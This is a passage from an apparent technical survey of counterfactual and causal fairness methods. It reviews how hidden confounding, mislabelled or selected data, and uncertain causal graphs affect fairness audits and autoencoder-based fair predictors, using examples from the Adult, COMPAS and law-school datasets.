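A hidden confounder can also link two features. Suppose A raises grades G by 10 points, each point of G raises an exam score L by 0.5 points, and A has no other effect on L. Unrecorded motivation raises both G and L. A regression of L on G and A then attributes part of motivation's effect to G, and the coefficient on G might be 0.8 instead of 0.5. To match the observed gap of 5 points in L, the estimated direct effect of A must be −3, since 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5.

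In a linear model, this mistake does not harm counterfactual fairness, because flipping A still moves G by 10 points and L by 5. It does harm path-specific fairness, because an auditor would find a direct effect of −3 where none exists. If the effects are nonlinear or interact, the errors no longer cancel, and the mistake harms counterfactual fairness too.

### The worst case for a given amount of confounding

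In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) set out to measure confounding between features. They use *additive noise models*, in which each feature is a function of its direct causes plus a normally distributed error. They build each function from polynomial terms, which allow curves and interactions. A correlation p between the errors of two features represents a hidden confounder.

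They describe their result as the largest difference between two counterfactually fair predictors, one of which confounding has biased. In practice they train one predictor and compare its outputs for two versions of each person:

1. Fit Model A, which assumes independent errors, and train a predictor that uses only the errors. Under Model A this predictor is counterfactually fair.
2. Fit Model B, which has the same arrows but correlated errors.
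3. Use Model B to generate each person's features under the other value of the attribute.
4. Compute the errors of these generated features with Model A's equations, and feed them to the predictor.

*Counterfactual unfairness* is the average squared difference between the predictions for the real and the generated features. It would be zero if Model A were right. An expert sets a limit on the size of p, and the method searches within that limit for the correlations that produce the most unfairness. The expert can also start from an unacceptable level of unfairness and judge whether the confounding needed to reach it is plausible.

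With two features, the worst case is at the limit, so the calculation is fast. With more features, the program must search for the worst case because the correlations constrain one another. For example, if two errors are uncorrelated with each other and a third is equally correlated with both, its correlation with each cannot exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Kilbertus and colleagues applied the method to the law-school data, with race as the attribute and an added arrow from GPA to LSAT. They also applied it to the 2014 staff survey of the UK's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. On both datasets, unfairness jumps as soon as p moves away from zero and rises again at the highest values. In between, from roughly 0.1 to 0.9 on the law-school data, it grows only slowly, so it would make little difference to an expert whether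 p is nearer 0.2 or 0.8. The researchers suspect that a small misfit of the model causes the initial jump and that numerical instability causes the late rise.

At every level of confounding, the fair predictor scored better than two baselines, one that used every column and one that left out only race. However, Kilbertus and colleagues scored the baselines differently, by how far their predictions on real records differed from the fair predictor's. A baseline can differ from the fair predictor only because it uses more information about grades, so the comparison does not show that the fair predictor would be less unfair if Model B were true.

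The method also assumes that no hidden confounder connects race to the features. The example with C therefore lies outside it.

### Bounds when the attribute itself is confounded

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows hidden confounders between the attribute and the outcome, the features the attribute affects, or other background features. It divides the gap between groups into a direct effect, an indirect effect through other features, and a spurious part from non-causal correlation, and requires each to be close to zero. It does not study counterfactual fairness.

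With hidden confounding, the data do not determine these three quantities, so Schröder and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest value each could have. An analyst limits the confounding with a number Γ, where 1 means none. For example, if half the people with a given background have A = 1 and Γ = 2, a hidden factor may be between 0.67 and 1.33 times as common among those with A = 1 as among everyone with that background. Larger values of Γ allow more confounding and give wider bounds.

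They then train a neural network to predict the outcome while keeping the worst-case value of each effect below a chosen threshold. The table shows the bounds, averaged over five runs, on simulated data with strong confounding between the attribute and the outcome.

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there is no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
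| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The predictor that does not account for hidden confounding removes most of the indirect effect but leaves much of the direct effect. Accounting for worst-case confounding brings the direct effect close to zero, but the improvement is about as large as the variation between runs of the simpler fair model (0.05).

Schröder and colleagues also predicted the prison sentences of drug offenders from a US survey of inmates. The unconstrained network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the constrained one predicted similar average sentences for both groups. The constraint therefore changed the predictions, but nobody knows the true causal effects in these data. In the simulations, the bounds contained the true effects only when Γ was large enough, and with real data an analyst has to choose Γ by judgement or rough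 rules.

### When the records are wrong as well

A correct graph of how people's lives produce their records would still not be enough if the records misrepresent the people. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 standard fairness datasets for three such problems:

- **Proxy labels.** The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as when a court dataset records reconvictions instead of crimes. They found this in 69% of the datasets.
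- **Selection.** The data leave out part of the population, as when a bank knows only whether the people it lent to repaid. They found this in 85%.
- **Other policies.** The organisation affects the outcome by another decision, such as the interest rate it charges a borrower. They found this in 85% as well.

Every dataset had at least one of the three problems, and about 60% had all of them. The Dutch welfare data have at least two, because the label marks detected violations and the sample contains only people who received welfare.

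Fawkes and colleagues draw each problem as a causal graph, choose how severe it may be, and use an optimisation program to find the worst value of a fairness measure consistent with the data. On Adult, they trained a classifier to satisfy equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. If up to 5% of the labels are wrong and 5% of the population is missing, the true violation could be as large as the measure allows. This is partly because high-earning women make up only about 3.6% of Adult, so errors in 5% of the labels could affect all of them.

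These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to fall in the most damaging places. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs further assumptions to get informative bounds, but those assumptions can also be misleading. In a test on court records, the researchers removed one arrow from the graph, so that recording errors no longer depended on a defendant's other features. The bounds on the false positive rate narrowed sharply, and those on the false negative rate narrowed to a single value. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that an analyst can see which ones produce the result.

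Their main experiments concern group fairness measures, of which demographic parity was the most robust. It does not use the outcome label, so wrong labels cannot distort it.

### Learning the graph from the data

Instead of trusting an expert's graph, researchers can use *causal discovery*, in which an algorithm infers the graph from patterns of dependence in the data. Many algorithms can only narrow the choice to a *Markov equivalence class*, a set of graphs that imply the same independences. For instance, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all make A and C independent once B is known.

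In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) measured how much this ambiguity matters. They applied several algorithms to Adult and to COMPAS, court records from Broward County, Florida, that researchers use to predict reoffending. Whenever an algorithm did not determine an arrow's direction, they calculated the fairness measures for each possible direction. *Indirect discrimination* here means the part of an effect that passes only through features they consider unfair for it to pass through, such as age and marital status.

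| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, total effect of race | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| COMPAS, indirect discrimination by race | −0.064 | 0.096 |
| Adult, total effect of sex, one algorithm | 0.157 | 0.196 |
| Adult, indirect discrimination by sex, two algorithms | −0.003 | 0.184 |

A positive value means discrimination against non-white defendants or women. On COMPAS, reversing the single arrow between race and age turns indirect discrimination against non-white defendants into discrimination in their favour.

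As with age and ethnicity in the Dutch welfare data, that arrow is implausible in either direction, and a hidden common cause or selection could explain the correlation. Most of the algorithms assume that neither is present, so some of the disagreement comes from graphs we can reject from basic knowledge.

The same is true of sex and age in Adult. An analyst who lets them correlate without an arrow between them would adjust for age and get the lower total effect of 0.157. DCEVAE's graph also lets age correlate with sex, so its estimate of 0.1831 may be too high. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different columns and versions of the data.

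Even the same algorithm can give different graphs for the same dataset. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three algorithms on the Adult dataset. Two of them, PC and GES, found a direct arrow from sex to income. Binkytė and colleagues had found no such arrow with either algorithm, but they used fewer columns and imposed a time order. Zanna and colleagues' third algorithm, FCI, which allows for hidden confounders, left every route from race, sex and age to income unresolved.

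Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors attach a *Causal Card* to each fairness claim, listing the graphs considered, the assumptions, the known omissions and whether the finding holds in every graph. In their card for the Adult dataset, they classify the causal routes from protected attributes to income as unresolved. They have not tested whether such cards change what organisations do.

### How accurate learned graphs are

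In *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024) tested causal discovery algorithms on data generated from eight known graphs with between 5 and 37 variables. They ran each algorithm with and without two pieces of background knowledge: ordinary features cannot cause sensitive attributes, and the outcome cannot cause anything else. The table gives correct and wrong arrows as percentages of the number of arrows in the true graph.

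| Algorithm | Correct, no knowledge | Correct, with knowledge | Wrong, no knowledge | Wrong, with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 54% | 55% | 33% | 22% |
| Hill climbing | 58% | 73% | 38% | 19% |
| LiNGAM | 52% | 69% | 98% | 68% |

Background knowledge helps, and hill climbing performs best, but even hill climbing with background knowledge misses about a quarter of the true arrows. More data help only partly. With 10,000 records and background knowledge, the three algorithms together found 71% of the true arrows, but they also added wrong arrows equal to 41% of the number of true arrows.

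Cohausz and colleagues also checked whether the learned graphs led to the right conclusions about fairness. With background knowledge, hill climbing recognised more than 75% of the sensitive attributes that influence the outcome, but only about 35% of those whose direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions. *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning* (2025), a longer journal version, likewise concludes that background knowledge makes both the graphs and the fairness assessments more accurate, and stresses the need to include the people affected.

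The workshop study shows how much background knowledge about the order of events can help an algorithm when that knowledge is always correct. It did not test graphs drawn by experts alone, so it does not show whether an expert's complete graph would beat a learned one. According to *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (2024), learned graphs often disagree with expert knowledge in complex fields.

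Data are more useful for rejecting an expert's graph than for replacing it. In FairTrade, for example, age was ruled out as a base variable because it correlated with ethnicity. A simple test on the Adult dataset could check DCEVAE's assumption that age is unrelated to marital status among women. A graph with more arrows implies fewer independences, so it is harder to reject, and passing such a test is weaker evidence for it.

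### Many graphs and one audit

Since neither experts nor algorithms can be sure of a single graph, an auditor can repeat the audit for many. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, propose such a procedure. Ten variables already allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, so the method considers only those that a discovery algorithm finds plausible:

1. State what experts agree on, such as which variables come first in time and which arrows are impossible.
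2. Draw many random samples from the training records, with replacement, and run a discovery algorithm on each sample under these constraints.
3. List every graph in each equivalence class that the algorithm returns, and pool the graphs from all samples.
4. Fit linear equations to each graph and use them to generate a counterfactual record for each person.
5. Feed the records to the classifier under audit and count how many decisions change.

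The *positive switch rate* is the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if their attribute changed, and the *negative switch rate* is the reverse. Each graph gives its own rates. The method reports the average of each rate across the graphs, along with the interval that contains 95% of the results.

Valério and colleagues also calculate how much the graphs themselves disagree. An arrow that appears in a fraction p of the graphs has an entropy of

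H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With base-2 logarithms, this measure is 1 for an arrow that appears in half of the graphs and about 0.47 for one that appears in 90%. They average it over all arrows, and separately over the arrows among the attribute and its descendants.

#### Simulated data

The first experiment has a binary attribute A, two features X₁ and X₂, and an outcome that depends on both features. The table gives the results of changing A from 0 to 1 for a logistic regression that does not take A as an input.

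| Constraint | Graphs | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| A comes before both features | 109 | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| Stricter ordering | 100 | 0.576 | 0.500 to 0.626 |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 209 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 100 | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |

In the simulation, none of the features cause A, so it is correct to place A before them in the graph. Adding this constraint raises the average rate from 0.205 to 0.579. Without it, the figures are consistent with about a third of the graphs giving a rate near 0.58 and the rest giving almost zero. In that case, hardly any graphs have a rate near the average of 0.205, and the wide interval is more useful than the average.

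Banning the arrow from A to X₁ produces a narrow interval around the wrong answer. The true graph evidently contains this arrow, since more than half of the negative predictions switch when the order is right. An auditor who ruled out the arrow would be highly confident that the classifier is fair. The interval covers only the graphs that the constraints allow, so it can't be used to detect a false constraint.

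#### COMPAS

From the court records, Valério and colleagues kept only African-American and Caucasian defendants, then trained three classifiers to predict reoffending within two years without race as an input. They ran one audit without constraints and another that put race, age and sex first and allowed no arrows among them, which reduced the number of graphs from 1,061 to 352.

With the constraints, changing defendants' race from Caucasian to African-American switched 42.2% of the random forest's predictions of no reoffending, 28.8% of the gradient-boosted classifier's and 26.5% of logistic regression's. The intervals are very narrow, at 41.7% to 42.3% for the random forest and 28.8% to 28.8% for the gradient-boosted classifier.

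The switch rates vary little across the graphs, even though the arrows differ. Adding the constraints raised the entropy among race and its descendants from 0.259 to 0.329. The example of grades and exam scores suggests why the switch rates still vary so little. Once the constraints rule out any cause of race and any link between race, age and sex, linear equations give nearly the same total effect of race however the arrows run among juvenile offences, prior convictions and the current charge. Much of the narrowness of the intervals therefore comes from assumptions that all the graphs share.

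The procedure also assumes no hidden confounders. If an auditor applied it to the ten-point gap in test scores and put A first, no graph in the pool would contain C, so the auditor would conclude from any sample with a clear gap that A causes it. By contrast, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) allows hidden confounders in its analysis of COMPAS and calculates bounds, but it uses background knowledge to reduce the candidates to a single graph for each attribute.

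#### Adult

Valério and colleagues audited classifiers trained on the Adult dataset for bias by sex, drawing 10 random samples instead of 100. Without constraints on the causal graph, the audit pointed to no discrimination, but with high uncertainty. They then placed age, native country, race and sex before all other variables in the graph and banned arrows among those four. With these constraints, the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women.

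Again the graphs became less certain, with average entropy rising from 0.496 to 0.666, while the fairness result became more certain. Valério and colleagues suggest that rising entropy means the data do not support the new constraints. If so, the more certain fairness result comes from the audit whose assumptions fit the data less well. They also offer a milder explanation, that the constraints removed arrows that were consistent but unrealistic. The paper's figures for the constrained audit contain an error. They list 29 equivalence classes but only 16 graphs, even though every class contains at least one graph and 10 samples can produce at most 10 classes.

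The pooling step counts every graph equally, so a sample that leaves many graphs in its equivalence class influences the average more than a sample that leaves few, even though it is less certain about the graph. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) reports that Singh and colleagues have since weighted each graph by how well it fits the data. These weights can help choose between equivalence classes, but the graphs within a class generally fit equally well.

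### What carries over to autoencoders

None of these studies used an autoencoder. Kilbertus and colleagues fitted polynomial regressions, Valério and colleagues fitted linear equations, and Schröder and colleagues used ordinary feed-forward networks. Fawkes and colleagues calculated bounds for logistic regression, naive Bayes and decision trees. The sizes of their effects are therefore weak evidence of how much FairTrade or DCEVAE would change under another graph.

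The ambiguity in the ten-point gap carries over fully to autoencoders. Models built on either explanation could reproduce the same distribution of groups and scores, so neither a low reconstruction error nor a high ELBO would show that a graph is correct. The stability that linear equations give the COMPAS audit carries over less well, because a neural decoder can learn curves and interactions. Arrows among the descendant features can therefore affect the counterfactuals even when the expert is right about what the attribute causes.

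Two autoencoder decoders with the same graph can fit the data equally well but generate different counterfactuals, as the reversed version of the score equation shows. An audit of many graphs would miss this additional source of error, and its interval would be too narrow because it includes only one answer per graph.

An organisation could still use the procedure on a small scale. If experts disagree about whether marital status and working hours are effects of sex, it could train DCEVAE on all four ways of sorting the two features and count the people whose predictions change. It would also have to train each version several times from different random starting points. Otherwise it could mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the graph.

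## Methods that ask less of the expert

An organisation that cannot settle on one graph can choose a method that leaves some arrows undecided, instead of auditing every candidate graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents such a method for predictors that use only recorded features. Its first author, Aoqi Zuo, is not the Zuo who led *Counterfactually Fair Representation*.

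### Certain and possible descendants

The method starts from a Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that a discovery algorithm cannot tell apart. These graphs agree on the direction of some arrows and disagree on others, which appear as plain lines. An expert can then fix the direction of any line they are sure about. Each feature is now one of the following:

- a *definite descendant* of the sensitive attribute, if it is a descendant in every remaining graph
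- a *definite non-descendant*, if it is a descendant in none of them
- a *possible descendant*, if the graphs disagree

Checking every graph would take too long, so Zuo and colleagues prove a rule that works directly on the partly directed graph. Suppose plain lines, which mean the direction of influence is unknown, connect religion to neighbourhood and to school. Neighbourhood and school have no line between them, and both influence an exam result. They cannot both be causes of religion, because two unconnected causes of the same variable leave a pattern of dependence that the algorithm would have detected. Religion must therefore influence at least one of them, and through it the exam result. This makes the exam result a definite descendant of religion, while neighbourhood and school are only possible descendants.

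A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever graph in the class is true. Adding the possible descendants makes it more accurate but may make it unfair. Zuo and colleagues compared the two predictors on data simulated from random graphs, 100 of each size. They measured error as root mean squared error and unfairness as the average difference between a person's predictions in the real and imagined worlds.

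| Variables in graph | Error: all features | Error: true non-descendants | Error: definite non-descendants | Error: possible descendants added | Unfairness: only A omitted | Unfairness: possible descendants added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.621 | 1.065 | 1.137 | 1.031 | 0.200 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.595 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.818 | 0.165 | 0.019 |
| 30 | 0.597 | 0.849 | 1.024 | 0.797 | 0.143 | 0.020 |
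| 40 | 0.600 | 0.766 | 0.800 | 0.755 | 0.075 | 0.009 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from the fairness requirement. With 10 variables, a predictor built with the true graph has an error of 1.065, and not knowing the graph adds only 0.072. Using the possible descendants as well recovers that loss and leaves about an eighth of the unfairness of a model that only omits the attribute. However, Zuo and colleagues derived the equivalence classes from the true graphs, so these figures don't reflect the mistakes that discovery algorithms make, which Cohausz and colleagues found to be common.

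If the expert adds one fact, that nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute, no possible descendants remain. Zuo and colleagues prove that the predictor can then be as fair as if the whole graph were known. That fact seems safe to assume for sex, but the method also assumes that there are no hidden confounders and no selection. Under all these assumptions, a feature can depend statistically on the attribute only if the attribute affects it. Unless effects cancel exactly, the descendants are therefore the features that depend on the attribute, and an analyst could find them without a graph. The method then amounts to deleting every column associated with the attribute, and Le Quy and colleagues warn that this may leave little to predict from. The method would also treat age as an effect of ethnicity in the Dutch welfare data.

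Zuo and colleagues applied this version to the mathematics grades of 395 secondary-school students, with sex as the sensitive attribute. It identified four descendants of sex: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Removing them along with sex raised the error only from 3.49 to 3.51 and reduced unfairness from 0.76 to zero. The test guarantees this zero because, in the learned graph, changing sex leaves every other feature unchanged. With so few records, an algorithm can easily miss a weak effect of sex on a feature, and that feature is then treated as fair.

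This approach would be of little use on the Adult data, because the recorded non-descendants of sex barely help to predict income. The approach's sorting of features could serve as the input to DCEVAE, which needs nothing else from the expert. Zuo and colleagues leave latent variables to future work, because each graph in the class implies different ones.

### A hidden cause in place of an arrow

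In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables*, which appeared at ICLR 2025, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) add latent variables to a small hand-drawn graph. Their model, EXOC, starts from the Level 2 law-school model, in which a student's knowledge K and race both affect first-year grades. EXOC removes the arrow from race to grades and adds a latent variable S′ that causes both. Tian and colleagues give geography as an example of information behind a sensitive attribute, because where a population lives helps to predict its racial make-up.

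Another latent variable, S″, which the model infers from the outcome, lets the user trade accuracy for fairness. Training minimises

−ELBO + γ × average of ‖S′ − S″‖²

after rescaling the distance so that both terms start at a similar size. A higher γ pulls S′ and S″ together, which should make the predictions fairer and less accurate.

The user no longer has to describe how race directly affects the outcome, but has to assume that it has no direct effect. The method instead explains the link between race and the outcome by a hidden common cause, S′, like the confounder C in the example of the ten-point gap in test scores. Changing a student's race doesn't change S′, so the direct effect disappears. An appendix contradicts this by calling S′ a mediator between race and the outcome, since a mediator would change with race.

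Tian and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for linear models. With α and β as the weights of race and knowledge, they bound the change in the outcome when race changes from s to s*:

- old graph: |α(s* − s)| + 3√2 |β|σ_K
- EXOC: 3√(2(α̃²σ_S′² + β̃²σ̃_K²))

The tildes mark values in the new model, and each σ is a standard deviation. The paper concludes that EXOC's bound is lower because the race term matters more than the standard deviations, but whether it is lower depends on the values. If each product in the formulas equals 1, EXOC's bound is 6 and the old bound is 5.24. Both bounds also assume a new random draw of a student's knowledge in the imagined world, whereas Pearl's method keeps that knowledge the same.

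The table gives the results on real data, with race as the sensitive attribute. Unfairness is the maximum mean discrepancy between predictions under different races.

| Predictor | Law school: error | Law school: unfairness | Adult: accuracy | Adult: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.940 | 0 | 72.4% | 0 |
| All features | 0.883 | 574.0 | 79.1% | 78.4 |
| Race omitted | 0.917 | 48.7 | 80.0% | 21.7 |
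| Knowledge K only | 0.904 | 5.3 | 72.7% | 4.4 |
| CLAIRE | 0.910 | 7.9 | 73.7% | 5.1 |
| EXOC | 0.902 | 4.7 | 74.8% | 3.9 |

CLAIRE, the method from *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, needs no predefined graph. On the law-school data, EXOC is more accurate than the knowledge predictor, but by less than the variation between runs (0.005). Its lead is clearer on Adult, at 2.1 percentage points with lower unfairness, but EXOC still keeps only about a third of the full model's advantage over a constant prediction.

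Raising γ from 1 to 2 reduced unfairness as intended on simulated versions of the datasets, from 4.5 to 1.3 for the law school and from 3.5 to 1.8 for Adult. Accuracy on Adult fell from 76.5% to 74.6%, close to the 73.7% of a constant prediction. Some of the reduction in unfairness may therefore come from predictions that vary less for everyone.

These tests also use an autoencoder to measure unfairness. Tian and colleagues generate the counterfactual students with a network whose encoder receives the features and the outcome but not race, and they add a penalty that makes the latent variables similar across groups. Leaving race out of the encoder's input weakens this network in the same way as it weakens CF-VAE. The unfairness figures therefore depend on the accuracy of a model much like the older causal autoencoders, none of which is among the methods compared.

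### A latent variable for shared information

The model in *CAD-VAE*, published in the 2026 AAAI proceedings after a 2025 preprint, needs no causal graph at all. It needs only labels for the target Y and the sensitive attribute S, such as smiling and gender in a portrait. The encoder divides each image into four latent codes:

- z_Y for the target
- z_S for the sensitive attribute
- z_R for information that the two share
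- z_X for everything else

One classifier predicts the target from z_Y and z_R, and another predicts the sensitive attribute from z_S and z_R. The aim is that the two predictions, Ŷ and Ŝ, should be independent once z_R is known. The *conditional mutual information* measures how far they are from this:

I(Ŷ; Ŝ | z_R) = H(Ŷ | z_R) − H(Ŷ | Ŝ, z_R)

H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty. The difference is zero if knowing Ŝ reveals nothing further about Ŷ.

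Training uses a substitute for this quantity. Two opponent classifiers predict the target from z_S and the sensitive attribute from z_Y, and the encoder learns to keep their predictions uncertain. This does not ensure that the model's own two predictions are independent. Suppose z_Y and z_S contain the same random bit, z_R contains another, and each of the model's predictions is 1 when the two bits differ. Both opponents then do no better than chance, but the model's two predictions are always identical. A total-correlation penalty addresses this by pushing the codes to be independent of one another. A further term discourages z_R from containing all the information about both labels.

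Because z_R may influence the prediction, it works like a resolving variable in FairTrade, except that the accepted influences are learned in training. In FairTrade, people decided which influences of ethnicity to accept. The model also cannot distinguish an effect of gender from a feature that merely correlates with it. Replacing both z_S and z_R with the codes of another portrait gave men moustaches and women make-up, as expected from a change of gender. But if the men in the photographs are older than the women, z_R could also encode age, which would then change as well. DCEVAE has two latent variables to prevent this.

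On CelebA, the models predict whether a person is smiling, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table shows four of the six competing methods. Lower values are better for both fairness measures.

| Model | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | 89.2% | 0.076 | 0.072 |
| FairDisCo | 83.9% | 0.074 | 0.051 |
| FADES | 91.8% | 0.034 | 0.135 |
| GVAE | 91.9% | 0.047 | 0.131 |
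| CAD-VAE, preprint | 92.3% | 0.021 | 0.112 |
| CAD-VAE, published | 93.9% | 0.021 | 0.065 |

The model's parity gap on CelebA is more than 40% smaller in the published version of *CAD-VAE* than in the preprint. Its equalized-odds score and all the competitors' scores are the same to three decimal places. FFVAE's parity gap lies between the two CAD-VAE figures, so the change moves CAD-VAE ahead of FFVAE on that measure.

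The experiment reruns only one of the older autoencoders from the fairness tests above, FFVAE, which was compared with CF-VAE. FFVAE also trails CAD-VAE on coloured digits in which colour matches the digit 95% of the time, with 74.4% accuracy against 86.7%. The experiment leaves out graph-based models such as DCEVAE on the grounds that they need extra annotated data. But Kim and colleagues had already run DCEVAE on CelebA using that dataset's labels, so a comparison there looks feasible.

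### Neural causal models with a given graph

Kher, V and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, ask as much of the expert as the older autoencoders do. They accept the graph and try to generate better counterfactuals from it. In a *neural causal model*, as in CausalGAN's generator, a neural network takes the place of each structural equation. Kher and colleagues train it without an ELBO, using four terms:

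1. The generator must reproduce the distribution of features for each value of A.
2. A separate network infers the background variable U from a person's record. Records with inferred values of U must have the same joint distribution as records generated from random values of U.
3. If the model sets everyone's attribute to a′, the resulting features must have the same distribution as those of the people who really have A = a′.
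4. Optionally, each person's counterfactual features should stay close to their real ones.

The test score X = 50 + 10A + K shows what the last two terms add. A model like CEVAE, which stores the ten points in its latent variable, would still give people with A = 0 an average score of 50 after switching them to A = 1. Term 3 would detect this error, because the real average for A = 1 is 60. It would not detect the reversed equation, X = 60 − K for A = 1, which produces the right distribution but the wrong individual scores. Term 4 favours the original equation because it changes scores less. If K has a standard deviation of 10, the switch changes every score by 10 points under the original equation and by about 18 points on average under the reversed one. But no data support this preference for small changes over another rule.

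Term 3 also requires that no hidden confounder connects A to the features. If the prosperity of a family's region explained the ten-point gap, the term would still make the model attribute the gap to A.

Kher and colleagues also object that earlier work often measures fairness by comparing average predictions. Two normal distributions with the same mean but different spreads would pass this test, although counterfactual fairness requires the whole distributions to match. They therefore train the predictor with a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy.

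Kher and colleagues used 5,000 simulated insurance records and the Crimes dataset, which has 1,994 records and 121 features, and worked only with continuous variables. They compared their penalty with an ELBO-based method that Grari and colleagues published separately from SRCVAE. The new penalty does better in a chart of fairness against predictive performance, but the text doesn't include the numbers. Both lines in the chart use counterfactuals from Kher and colleagues' own generator, so the comparison tests only the penalty, not whether a neural causal model generates better counterfactuals than an autoencoder. They could have tested this on the simulated insurance data, because the equations behind those data determine the exact counterfactuals.

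### A written model against an autoencoder

Generali Lince and colleagues compared two sources of the background variable, a hand-specified structural model and an autoencoder. Their method corrects an existing model's predictions without retraining it. It needs each person's sensitive attribute and an estimate V of their ability, but not the full causal graph.

The correction compares people of similar ability. Suppose a student's predicted grade is higher than that of 70% of such students in the same group. If that rank corresponds to a grade of 60 in this group and 66 in another group of equal size, students at that rank in either group receive 63. In general,

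fair prediction = Σ w_s′ F⁻¹(r | V, s′)

where r is the student's rank within their own group, w_s′ is the share of group s′ in the population, and F⁻¹ returns the prediction at that rank. Among all counterfactually fair predictions, this one stays closest to the best unconstrained prediction in squared error, given the assumptions about ability.

In practice, the method divides ability into intervals. Wide intervals mix students of different ability, and narrow ones contain too few students to estimate the ranks. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, with the best width, the upper limit on unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so halving the limit takes about eight times as much data. A user can also average the original and corrected predictions. In the ideal case, an equal mix leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and adds a quarter as much squared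 error as the full correction.

For the law-school data, they compared black and white students, taking V either from the Level 2 equations of Kusner and colleagues or from a variational autoencoder. Figures are relative to the uncorrected model, which scores 1 on each measure. Conditional unfairness compares students with the same estimated ability, while the group gap does not adjust for ability.

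| Source of V | Method | Error | Conditional unfairness | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written equations | Predict from V alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Written equations | Equalise groups, ignoring V | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| Written equations | Optimal transport | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Autoencoder | Predict from V alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | Equalise groups, ignoring V | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
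| Autoencoder | Optimal transport | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

With the written equations, the method removes more than 99% of the conditional unfairness and raises the error by 5.4%. With the autoencoder, it removes 80% and raises the error by 0.2%. The two unfairness figures may not be directly comparable, however, because each is based on a separate estimate of ability.

The group gap does not have this problem, and the written equations do far better on it. If V were independent of race, a predictor that uses V alone would show no gap between the groups. With the written equations it shows almost none, but with the autoencoder 69% of the original gap remains, so the autoencoder's "ability" still contains a good deal of information about race. That would explain why its predictions are more accurate. The score of 16.6 is also consistent with this, because if V already separates the groups,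 students with the same V receive similar predictions to begin with, and equalising the groups as a whole drives those predictions apart. Generali Lince and colleagues conclude that their method remains stable with the autoencoder, but the group gap suggests that the method mostly preserves the information about race in V.

The comparison favours written equations in one respect, because the law-school data are simple enough for people to write equations for them. It also tests only one autoencoder on one dataset. Still, the leak appears in a simple case, where an autoencoder should be easiest to check.

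In their simulated data, ability (V) raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other, as in the reversed score equation. A method that ignores ability and matches high feature values in one group with high values in the other leaves a quarter of the original unfairness. The optimal-transport method removes nearly all of the original unfairness because it receives the true ability.

### Assumptions that nobody writes down

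Of these methods, FairPFN (2025) requires the least from the user, who supplies a table of records and marks the sensitive column but does not draw a graph. Its designers trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on many datasets simulated from random causal models. The experiments by Tian and colleagues, by Kher and colleagues and in the CAD-VAE paper do not include FairPFN, so they do not show how it compares with those methods or with the older autoencoders.

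When several explanations fit the records equally well, the one such a model favors depends on what its simulator produced. If nothing caused the sensitive attribute in the simulated models, the network has learned to treat a ten-point gap between groups as an effect of the attribute. If hidden confounders were common, it may treat only part of the gap as an effect and leave the rest in place.

A drawn graph at least lets a critic find the claim to dispute. A woman disadvantaged by DCEVAE's predictions can argue that it was wrong to list marital status as an effect of sex. Even CF-VAE's concept-level arrows can be challenged this way. In CAD-VAE, the corresponding decision depends on what information ended up in z_R, and she would need to run a series of tests on the trained network to find out. With FairPFN, she would have to show that the simulated models used for training were a poor guide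 to how sex affects marital status, even though the training data included neither variable.

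## How the models compare, and what their tests can show

To challenge one of these models or choose between them, a reader needs to know what each one assumes. The table compares the six main models.

| Model | What the expert supplies | Latent variable that carries demographic information | What the predictor may use | How the researchers measured fairness | Did they vary the graph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
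| Fair Causal VAE | the attribute, treatment and outcome | none intended, but no penalty prevents it | the attribute and all features | estimated effects and accuracy gap, checked against a simulation | yes, by removing one arrow |
| Hospital model | the attribute and outcome | none intended, and a penalty discourages it | the latent variable and the attribute | change in predictions for counterfactual patients that the model generates | no |
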